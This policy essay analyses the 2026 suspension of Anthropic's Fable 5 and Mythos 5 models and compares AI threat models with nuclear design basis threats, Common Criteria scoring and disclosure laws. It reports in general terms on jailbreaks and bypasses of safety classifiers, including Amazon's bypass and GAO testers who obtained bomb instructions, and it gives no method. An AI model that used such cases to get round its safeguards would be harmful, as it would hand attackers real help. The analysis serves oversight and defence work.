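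This is strong evidence about attackers working alone. Anthropic admits that the bounty hunters could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, but most lone attackers would probably do no better.

The same evidence is much weaker support for a claim to withstand a state. A hypothetical team of 20 people, each working 50 hours a week, would match the public programme's 1,000 hours in one week, and it could automate its attacks. Its members might also need less help from the model. If the classifiers stop a session after 27 turns, an experienced hacker may be able to finish an exploit that a beginner could not. The British institute made progress in only days, although it cautions that its time and effort do not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

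Anthropic had already conceded part of this point for biology in the system card, which said that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think that such states were prioritising the attempt, or that the risk of such access was higher than for other models on the market.

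### The attackers the government seems to have had in mind

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so outsiders have to infer which attackers worried him. The best clue is the law he cited. An online Harvard Law Review essay notes that he relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that he wrote in his letter of 30 June that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who isn't supposed to have it. Both clues suggest that he was worried about foreign states.

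If so, Anthropic and the government could have accepted every test result and still disagreed about the release. Anthropic had shown that breaking the safeguards was hard for individuals and took skilled testers days. An official worried about Russian or Chinese military intelligence would want to know what a large team could do in months, and no test had lasted that long. Even the minor bypass would matter to that official, because Amazon found it within days of the release and a state could try to build on it.

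This interpretation fits the legal basis, but other motives may have mattered too. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and the company was fighting the label in court. Some officials were frustrated on 12 June that they could not immediately reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the source close to the company said he was on the phone within an hour. During the talks, some officials wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better, an acknowledgement that a disagreement about attackers would not require.

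The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. This suggests that its concern about who could use the most capable models extended beyond Anthropic.

### Nationality as an attacker class

There are reasons to define an attacker class by nationality. Most people who work for a foreign intelligence service are foreign nationals, and a passport is easier to check than an intention. Foreign governments can also put pressure on their own citizens. But nationality is a poor guide to skill, intent or resources, as some invented examples show:

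| Person | Barred by the order? | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian accountant who uses Fable 5 for spreadsheets | Yes | Practically none |
| British government tester looking for weaknesses in the safeguards | Yes | Practically none, and the work reduces risk |
| American criminal with hacking experience | No | Considerable |
| American contractor secretly paid by a foreign state | No | High |
| Foreign spy using a stolen American account | Yes, but a check might not catch them | High |

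The British tester is a realistic example, because the AI Security Institute was still testing Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released it. The institute's staff would presumably have needed an American licence to continue.

The class also contains far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose that Fable 5 had 100 million foreign users and 10,000 of them worked for hostile states. A perfect nationality check would bar 9,999 harmless people for every dangerous one. A real check would do worse, because spies have more reason than harmless users to evade it. Some attackers in Anthropic's records already hid their location or used stolen access keys.

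The Harvard Law Review explains that the legal definition of a foreign national excludes lawful residents of the United States. A Russian citizen who was a lawful resident could therefore have kept access under the order, while a citizen of an American ally living abroad could not.

Enforcing such a limit would also require companies to collect information that many don't have. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. A business that gives its staff access to a model would have to establish its employees' nationality.

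The Commerce Department adopted a different criterion on 26 June. According to Tech Policy Press, Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This seems a better limit, because someone can examine an organisation's security and its reasons for wanting the model. It still relies on each organisation to know whether any of its employees work for a foreign state.

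### Whether the ban cost defenders more than attackers

Officials had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic had considered an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous for broad release. In March, Nicholas Carlini, one of its security researchers and a well-known sceptic about AI hacking, advised his colleagues not to release it yet. The White House wanted American companies and agencies to repair as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. Officials could also reverse a suspension within days, unlike the theft of a military secret.

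Homeland Security Newswire argues against the ban because AI could shift the balance in favour of defenders if as many of them as possible have it, even if some attackers gain access too. It expects adversaries to get advanced AI eventually, and so argues that each week without the models wastes part of the short time defenders are ahead.

How much a two-week pause in finding flaws harms defenders depends on whether they can repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. Mythos had already found more than 10,000, and companies were unsure how they would test and install all the patches before hackers exploited the flaws. If defenders can't keep up, the pause harms them less than Homeland Security Newswire suggests, but if they can, it leaves flaws open that they could have fixed.

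The suspension also has to be judged separately for each model. If Fable 5's safeguards worked, suspending it deprived attackers of almost nothing, because they could get the same hacking help from Opus 4.8, which was still available. Defenders lost a stronger model for tasks the classifiers are meant to allow, such as writing secure code and analysing logs, and everyone else lost it for ordinary work. The ban on Fable 5 makes sense only if a state had a real chance of breaking the safeguards. Suspending Mythos 5 hurt defenders more directly, because the model was already restricted to vetted partners who used it to find flaws. The benefit of suspending it depended on whether outsiders had gained access, which is the less well supported of the two reported triggers.

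Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the result. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. This argument is good if the government was enforcing a general rule, but weaker if officials were responding to the particular danger of a model that, without its safeguards, is much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's most capable model for general use.

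Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It says it received only verbal evidence in this case. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. A review might have revealed the mismatch between a rule about military intelligence in a few countries and a ban on foreigners from every country.

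### What changed when service resumed

| | At release | After the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 | General release | General release, with no nationality limit |
| Access to Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | At first, a set of American organisations; talks continued about other partners |
| Amazon's technique | Could get past the classifiers | Blocked in over 99% of cases, at the cost of blocking more innocent coding requests |
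| Stated limit for cyberattacks | Several days of expert effort | Also a detailed list of the uses that the classifiers should block or allow |
| Promises to the government | Testing before release, under earlier agreements | Wider early access to models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and joint research |

Anthropic's new list sets limits by type of use. The classifiers should block malware, the automatic creation of exploits and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. They aren't meant to block every search for flaws, because defenders depend on such searches. Anthropic says it will keep blocking some professional security work until it is better able to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

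Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A jailbreak gets the highest score for help if it produces expert-level work or significantly speeds up experts. This improves on the earlier cyber template, which counted faster work only if it moved the attacker up a rank.

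The score for how easily attackers can obtain a jailbreak is less suitable when the attacker is a state. A technique that takes months of specialist work can score zero, which is sensible if the main worry is that thousands of people will copy it. A state can put in those months and may prefer a technique that nobody else has. Reviewers may raise the overall rating if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they would need to have a state attacker in mind.

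None of these changes does much to close a state's other routes, such as finding a private jailbreak, setting up an American front company or stealing the weights. Anthropic also reports that testers from the Commerce Department's AI centre consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the department was worried about foreign states, the new classifier is unlikely to be why it lifted the ban. Officials may have decided that Amazon's bypass was less serious than feared, or accepted Anthropic's promises of early access and prompt warnings in place of evidence that the safeguards would withstand a state.

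## Nuclear plants and certified products: attackers described in writing

Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department had published a description of the attacker that Fable 5 had to withstand, so it was hard to tell what they disagreed about. American nuclear regulators have published such a description since 1979, and plant operators build their defences around it. Makers of security products instead use Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories score how much effort an attack takes, regardless of who carries it out. Responsibility for attackers stronger than the defences are required to withstand falls to the state for nuclear plants and mostly to the buyer for certified products.

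### The attacker in the nuclear rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, calls its description of an attacker the design basis threat. The NRC says operators must be able to defend against this attacker "with high assurance". One version covers sabotage that could release radiation, and another covers theft of material that could go into a bomb. *Purpose and scope*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists almost identical attributes for the two.

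| Attribute | Public description |
|---|---|
| Number | Not given |
| Formation | One group at one entrance, several groups at several entrances, groups combined with individuals, or separate individuals |
| Training | Well trained, including military skills; dedicated, and willing to kill or be killed; able to identify the equipment they need to reach |
| Inside help | An employee who supplies information, disables alarms, opens the way or joins the attack |
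| Weapons | Weapons such as hand-held automatics with silencers and long-range accuracy |
| Equipment | Explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water |
| Other threats | An insider, a vehicle bomb on land or water, and a cyberattack |

These attackers are much more capable than the novices in most AI misuse arguments. They have specialist training, and someone inside the plant may be helping them.

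The NRC deliberately leaves out the number of attackers, because attackers who learned that the guards had prepared for eight people could bring twelve. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations described the attackers as "several persons". The NRC now keeps details such as their number, their exact weapons and the size of their bombs in separate documents, which only people with a need to know and a background check may read. But this also means that people who live near a plant can't find out how many attackers its guards have prepared for.

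The NRC publishes the types of attacker and withholds the quantities, so outsiders can at least object that a type is missing. Anthropic did nearly the opposite for misuse of Claude Opus 4, keeping the details of its threat models internal, including which attackers it had considered.

The description also varies by site. Some licensees do not have to plan for attackers with vehicles or vehicle bombs, and those that store spent fuel under a general licence do not have to plan for a bomb on a boat. Other provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations limit a licensee's duty to stopping attacks "up to and including" the design basis threat. The defences must have several layers, so that one failure does not defeat them all. The NRC tests the guards at each operating plant at least every three years, with mock attackers who try to reach vital equipment.

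### Turkey Point and the enemy exclusion

In the 1960s, Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, on the coast south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who intervened in the licensing case, argued that the company should have to protect them against an attack from Cuba. The idea was not far-fetched, since the Cuban missile crisis had happened only a few years earlier.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, refused to require this. In September 1967 it made the refusal a general rule, which is still in force as section 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), in the Code of Federal Regulations. An applicant does not have to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person", or against weapons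 that the United States uses in its own defence.

Siegel challenged the rule in court. In *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it. The Commission had given several reasons:

- No practicable reactor design could withstand the full range of modern weapons.
- Defending the country against enemies is the job of the armed forces and the internal security agencies.
- A licensing hearing is a poor place to assess a foreign government's intentions or the strength of American defences, especially since much of the evidence is secret.

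AI developers can make versions of the first and third arguments. Anthropic has said it can't withstand the most capable states alone, and a company has no access to most intelligence about foreign weapons programmes. The second argument is harder for them to make, because it requires a government that already provides the defence.

The rule remains, and as of May 2026 a newer part of the Code of Federal Regulations repeats the exclusion almost word for word, under *Attacks and destructive acts*.

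The exclusion of enemies of the United States has no sharp boundary, however. A terrorist group with military training might be an enemy of the United States and also match the design basis threat. Guards can't tell during an attack who sent the attackers, so in practice they have to resist anyone with the described capabilities. The exclusion matters most for capabilities that no guard force has to face, such as missiles. AI developers also have trouble telling who is behind an account, so a limit based on capabilities is easier to apply than one based on allegiance.

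### What makes the exclusion work

A power company can leave an attack by a foreign army out of its plans because the government that excused it has a military to defend against one. The United States could watch Cuban forces, intercept an attack and threaten retaliation, none of which Florida Power & Light could do.

The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a similar division of labour in its guidance on design basis threats. The state assesses the threats, decides which ones operators should defend against, and writes these into the design basis threat. The state keeps the main responsibility for more capable attackers, though operators may help. It therefore still plans for the excluded attackers, and an operator can ask the authorities what will happen if they come.

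Making the state responsible for stopping an attacker does not remove the risk. In the earlier invented example, AI added 850 deaths a year after safeguards, 800 of them through expert teams. If a government took responsibility for those teams and prevented half of the 800 deaths, 450 of the total would remain, far above the threshold of 100. It would have to prevent about 94% of the 800 to reach the threshold. A safety case that relies on the state therefore needs evidence of what the state can do, beyond a statute that makes it responsible.

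The American government has also taken on less responsibility than the exclusion might suggest. It accepts the task of defence, but the law on compensation for nuclear accidents leaves out claims arising from an act of war, so this scheme does not guarantee payment if the defence fails.

### Industry comments on the threat

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC strengthened the design basis threat, requiring plants to prepare for more attackers, a wider range of weapons and larger vehicle bombs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the revision process in 2006 and found it generally logical. The number of attackers in the revised threat was close to what the NRC's threat analysts had first recommended.

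But the analysts had also asked the nuclear industry for comments. Companies objected to some of the proposed weapons, and the analysts then changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. The GAO found that the process made it look as if the NRC had considered what companies could feasibly defend against instead of what terrorists could do, though it did not conclude that the industry had dictated the changes. It recommended that someone other than the threat analysts collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners set criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle.

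The second recommendation matters because the design basis threat combines two judgements. Suppose analysts think that 20 attackers might come, and a private guard force can reasonably stop ten. If the NRC gives cleared officials both judgements, they know that the state has to deal with the other ten. If the analysts instead lower their estimate to ten because the guards can't stop more, the record omits the other ten attackers, who might still come.

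AI developers currently make both judgements themselves. Anthropic decides which attackers matter, what its safeguards can do about them, and when to revise the definition, as it did with the new-weapons threshold in May 2026. It may have good technical reasons for each decision, but nobody outside the company is responsible for keeping the two judgements separate.

### The dispute over aircraft

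The NRC (2007) published a revised rule after a proposal in November 2005 and a period of public comment. World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations* that the threat described in the new rule included attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air. Leaving out air attacks was an obvious target for criticism only six years after terrorists had flown airliners into buildings.

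A campaign group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned the NRC to make operators build shields of steel beams and cables around their reactors. The commissioners closed that petition when they approved the new rule. Their voting record, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (NRC, 2007), shows that the chairman, Dale Klein, approved the package subject to edits and Commissioner Gregory Jaczko disapproved part of it.

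The advocacy group Public Citizen and others then went to court. The NRC replied that a private guard force can't reasonably be expected to stop an airliner, and that the military and aviation security agencies protect the airspace. It had also ordered operators to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's decision.

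The reply is convincing about shooting down aircraft, since few people would want power companies to own anti-aircraft missiles. It is less convincing about the proposed shields, which would not need military powers. The dispute over shields was really about whether the extra protection was worth its cost, given what the government and the plants were already doing. Arguing that an attacker is the state's responsibility can hide this kind of disagreement.

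Operators still had to prepare for the excluded threat. In March 2009, the NRC required strategies for limiting fires and procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). An AI developer that can't keep a state out should likewise plan to limit the damage, for example by detecting unusual use sooner, withdrawing access quickly and alerting the authorities.

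### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria covers products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should counter and the conditions in which it should work. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, but usually only for less demanding levels of testing.

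When the laboratory finds a possible attack, it adds up points for five factors. The table uses the general scale in the scheme's evaluation manual. The example, a flaw in a firewall's login page, is invented.

| Factor | Official points | Skilled attacker finds the flaw | Someone publishes a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three months 10; rising to 19 for more than six months | Three weeks: 4 | Less than a day: 0 |
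| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | Manual available only under a confidentiality agreement: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 | A few hours on one device: 1 | A few minutes on one device: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 | Ordinary laptop: 0 | Ordinary laptop: 0 |
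| **Total** | | **14** | **1** |

The total shows how capable an attacker has to be. The product's rating depends on the easiest attack that works:

| Points for the easiest attack | Highest level of attacker that the product withstands |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | None |
| 10 to 13 | Basic |
| 14 to 19 | Enhanced-basic |
| 20 to 24 | Moderate |
| 25 or more | High |

The attack scores 14 points, so the firewall withstands enhanced-basic attackers but not moderate ones. If the attack took two weeks instead of three, it would score 12, and the firewall would withstand only basic attackers. Once someone publishes a tool for the attack, the unchanged firewall no longer withstands attackers at any of the four levels.

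The scale does not classify attackers as criminals or states, so three weeks of expert work counts the same whether a state or a talented student does it. This avoids arguments over who belongs to which group, but a buyer worried about a particular attacker has to work out what resources that attacker could use. RAND's tiers for thieves of model weights, by contrast, start from the operation's staff and budget.

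The scheme also makes clear what the manufacturer does not cover. A security target might list the assumptions that administrators are trustworthy and that the device is kept in a locked room. The buyer is then responsible for meeting both conditions. Because manufacturers publish these assumptions, a buyer who can't meet them knows that the certificate doesn't apply.

### Scoring a jailbreak

An example from AI gives some idea of how demanding the table is. Four people got past the classifiers on all eight questions in Anthropic's public challenge, after about 50 hours of work on average. If a laboratory gave 2 points for the time, 6 for expertise, and none for knowledge, access or equipment, the total of 8 would be too low for any rating.

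The laboratory might reasonably award more points. The participants had an automatic grader, which could count as specialised equipment and add 4 points, for a total of 12 and a basic rating. On a real service, account bans and monitoring might make access "moderate" and add another 4, raising the total to 16 and the rating to enhanced-basic. Evaluators using different judgement could therefore conclude from the same attack that the safeguards withstand no rated attacker or that they withstand the second level. Laboratories that test smart cards reduce such differences with detailed shared guidance, which AI evaluators would also need.

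This exercise shows that a safeguard can defeat nearly all contestants and still score poorly on a scale that counts only the easiest successful attack. It is not a fair rating of Anthropic's current models, because the challenge tested earlier classifiers. Repairs made after the attack, which AI developers rely on heavily, also add little to the score.

The AI industry is developing its own scale for grading jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading American developers, has published a draft that appears to build on the one Anthropic and its partners wrote after the Fable 5 suspension. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, compares the draft to CVSS, a widely used system for rating the severity of software flaws. The draft scores the same four things as the earlier scale, each from zero to three, and the score for capability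 gained limits how far the other three can raise or lower the result.

A high score on this scale means more danger, whereas under Common Criteria it means a more demanding attack. The Forum's scale compares a jailbreak with whatever attackers can already get elsewhere. If other models and black-market tools improve, a jailbreak that scores three for capability in 2026 could score zero in 2028. This helps a developer decide which flaw to repair first, but as evidence in a safety case it would let the developer's result improve because its rivals had become more dangerous. Anthropic avoids this in its weapons policy by comparing its models with a fixed 2023 baseline. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

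### How the three fields compare

| | Nuclear plants | Certified products | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the attacker? | The regulator | The manufacturer or a group of buyers, using a common scale | The developer, if anyone |
| Who may read the description? | Everyone sees the type; cleared people see the numbers | Everyone who reads the security target | It varies; the public often sees only a phrase |
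| Who tests the defences? | The regulator, with mock attackers | A licensed laboratory | The developer and testers it invites |
| Who covers stronger attackers? | The state | Mostly the buyer | Usually nobody by name |
| How does the evidence age? | Slowly, with reviews as threats change | It covers one version, normally for five years | Sometimes within days |

AI has made the most progress in the testing row, because government institutes and outside red-teamers now examine some models before release. Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) states that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

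A more basic difference is how quickly the threat changes. The NRC can base a rule on a threat that changes over years. It added vehicle bombs to its rule in 1994, after a lorry bomb exploded at the World Trade Center and an intruder drove through the gate at Three Mile Island, both in February 1993. Amazon's researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone publishes a new universal jailbreak for a model, the chance of at least one is 46% within a year and 95% within five years. A five-year certificate for such a model would be almost worthless. A developer could instead promise to withdraw its claim as soon as the safeguards fail a test, and to restore it only after testing the repair.

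### Whether any government has taken on state misuse

No government appears to have accepted responsibility for stopping foreign states from misusing commercial AI models, or for containing the harm, as the American government did for defending nuclear plants against foreign states in 1967. Governments do run intelligence services, armies and cyber defence agencies, which presumably reduce the risk. But a developer can't point to a rule that excuses it from withstanding foreign states and makes a public authority responsible for stopping them.

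The main measures of 2026 assign other tasks:

- **United States, executive branch.** President Trump's order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.
- **United States, Congress.** A bill introduced on 10 November would make the National Security Agency (NSA) review models for help with serious cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.
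- **United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), offers its expertise for common standards and states that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.
- **Australia.** The government plans to make companies maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents, under a new regulator. The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), notes that the announcement gives no thresholds for which companies or models it will cover.

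The American bill comes closest to giving a security agency a defined role, and the NSA knows more about foreign states than any developer does. But the review would only be a test before release, and the company would still have to withstand the attackers afterwards. The bill's deadline also means that a model could go on sale without a completed review.

The public also cannot see how the government's voluntary review works. IAPP reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the White House showed the outline to a handful of technology companies without publishing the specifics. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the outline. Some secrecy may be justified, but an agency can publicly describe the kind of attacker it has in mind and withhold the sensitive details, as the NRC does.

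Proposals from outside government would go a little further. *After Mythos*, by the research organisation IAPS, recommends that the NSA offer threat detection to developers and to the data centres that hold their weights, and that intelligence agencies track how adversaries use frontier AI. This would make the state responsible for part of the defence against theft, but it would do less to stop a foreign agency from misusing the ordinary service through a front company. OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, wants governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses and users each to secure the systems they control. This divides the work sensibly among suppliers and potential victims, but it does not settle who should deal with a hostile state.

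Defence would also be harder for the government in one respect than at Turkey Point. A reactor stays in one place, protected by the government that licensed it. But a foreign state may use an American model to attack people in Ukraine or its own citizens, whom the United States has not undertaken to defend. An exclusion modelled on the nuclear rule would leave these people unprotected unless their own governments agreed to take part.

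The GAO has tested how well AI safeguards withstand people posing as terrorists. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, described it in NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). Four undercover investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and within about 12 hours they had obtained detailed instructions from each, including how to build a bomb, which events to target and how to avoid the police. The test resembled the mock attacks on nuclear plants, except that no regulator had told the companies in advance which attacker they had to stop. Hassan did not describe the investigators' skills in the interview, so it is hard to judge which class of attacker they represent. She wants to forbid the release of models whose developers haven't proved that safeguards prevent such use, which would again put the duty on companies.

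### The November 2026 proposal for hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) draws the nuclear comparison most directly. It names no author or organisation, so readers can't tell who issued it or who would carry it forward. It proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, and publish the levels within six months. These agencies would include the standards institute NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse.

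This would move an important decision from developers to the government, and the examiners would see far more than outside researchers do now. But the proposal is based on the wrong part of nuclear practice for its purpose. It follows the Department of Energy's hazard categories, which rank nuclear facilities by how serious a release of material could be, and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Both mainly address what could escape and how much harm it would do, and neither describes a person trying to get in.

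The proposal names no attacker classes, so two examiners could agree on a model's hazard level and still disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. One might test them against a student with a week and the other against a military laboratory with a year. Under the proposal, the agencies would check the levels against real incidents, which would provide some information about attackers, but mostly about those who were caught. The agencies could fill the gap by adding a design basis threat to each hazard level. They would have to specify the attackers' skills, time, money and inside help, and name the public body responsible for dealing with more capable attackers.

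## Disclosure rules: what reviewers and the public are told about attackers

No AI regulator has written an equivalent of the design basis threat, so outsiders depend on what developers disclose. Until 2025, disclosure was almost entirely voluntary. The European Union, California and New York have since made rules about what developers must write down and who may read it. Only the European rules require a list of attackers, and that list covers theft of the model's weights, not misuse of the service.

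### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them, and signing it is voluntary. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but enforcement was not due to begin until 2 August 2026.

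A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security measures should stop. The goal must cover at least non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The glossary describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no initial access to the company. This description almost exactly matches RAND's third tier, so a signatory can't exclude criminal syndicates when it sets its goal for preventing theft.

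The minimum for insiders is also demanding, because the glossary's examples include senior managers and senior researchers. Anthropic's 2025 standard against theft excluded employees with access to systems that process the weights. A company whose Security Goal made the same exclusion would probably fall short. States are in scope only if the developer "expects" them, a word the code doesn't define. A model that is less capable than some open-weight model is exempt from the whole commitment, which makes sense because a thief could download the more capable model instead.

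The code has no equivalent duty for safeguards against misuse. It requires these safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as retraining and jailbreaking. It does not specify an attacker, so a developer can decide for itself what "sufficiently" means.

The misuse rules cover attackers indirectly. Developers must write scenarios in which each major risk could occur. An appendix, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the "misuse actors" relevant to the scenario. If the attacker in every scenario is a novice, testers need only a novice's skill to meet this requirement.

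A reviewer would still have grounds to object if a developer used only novice scenarios. The code's definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes lowering the barriers to entry for attackers and increasing the impact they could achieve. The first part mainly concerns novices, but the second also covers people who could already carry out an attack, and novice scenarios leave much of that second part unexamined.

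### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, by the time a model goes on sale. Its contents include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model;
- the results of risk modelling, which has to build on the scenarios;
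- the safeguards against misuse and their limitations; and
- the Security Goal, and how the security measures meet it.

The developer may redact only what national security law requires. The AI Office can also request detailed descriptions of the tests and safeguards.

A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version on time. The interim version must justify accepting the risks but need not include the Security Goal. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learns which attackers the developer intends to stop from stealing it.

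The public is entitled to much less. Developers only have to publish summaries to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risks and safeguards at a high level, but the code does not require it to include the Security Goal.

Independent testers could fill some of the gap. Signatories must normally give some testers free access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. For example, a team could publish a finding that the safeguards stopped students but not virologists.

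Whether the AI Office would notice that a report leaves out an attacker also depends on its staff. Such an omission is easy to overlook in a long report because every sentence may be true. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter praised the staff's quality but warned that there were too few of them and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines. They supported expanding the safety unit to 100 people.

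### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists governance, risk reduction, cybersecurity and the use of recognised standards among the required topics, but not a description of likely attackers.

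Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy this duty, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way to receive assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

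The law's definition of catastrophic risk is more informative about attackers than its disclosure rules are. It includes the risk of a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, whoever receives it. A developer that reports a low catastrophic risk is therefore making a claim about states as well as novices. The main exception is lawful activity by the US federal government. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer with evidence only about novices would be legally safer if it disclosed that limit.

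Two published frameworks suggest that the law lets companies choose how much to say about attackers. xAI dated its framework 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect, and Zhang found no description of attackers in it for either weapons or hacking. Anthropic published a separate framework in March 2026 to meet its legal obligations. For weapons, it mentions both people with basic technical backgrounds and moderately resourced teams with expert backing.

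New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Zhang cites the act, like the California law, as requiring developers to publish a safety policy and disclose information about how they evaluate their models. A developer could do both without describing an attacker. Williams and Freund point out that lawmakers in both states built on the safety frameworks that companies had already written. This may be why the requirements omit attackers, since a third of the twelve policies in Zhang's survey describe none.

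Illinois's SB 315 differs in its emphasis on audits. An auditor can read internal documents and question staff, so an audit could reveal much more than a published framework. But auditors often check only whether a company did what it promised. A company that promised to stop novices, and did, would pass such an audit even if more skilled attackers could do serious harm with its model. To catch this, the auditor would also have to ask whether the promise covers everyone who could do such harm.

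### Advice from the British institute

The British AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards are voluntary. They describe five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, plan them, gather evidence, plan further assessment after release, and justify the conclusion. The optional list of threat actors belongs in the first step, before any results exist.

The order matters because a developer that chooses its attacker after the tests can choose one its safeguards happened to stop. The AI Security Institute also expects developers to revisit their assumptions and threat models as conditions change. If developers record the original list, a reviewer can judge whether an update was justified or merely convenient.

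### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic introduced risk reports in version 3.0 of its policy and promised to publish one every three to six months. The reports cover public models and any internal ones that may pose significant extra risk. They also explain why the company decided to go ahead, which Williams and Freund say no other frontier developer does in a structured way.

Anthropic shares unredacted reports with its "regular-clearance" staff. Under version 3.0, an outside reviewer has to read a report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. The reviewer then assesses, among other things, whether the redactions materially change the conclusions.

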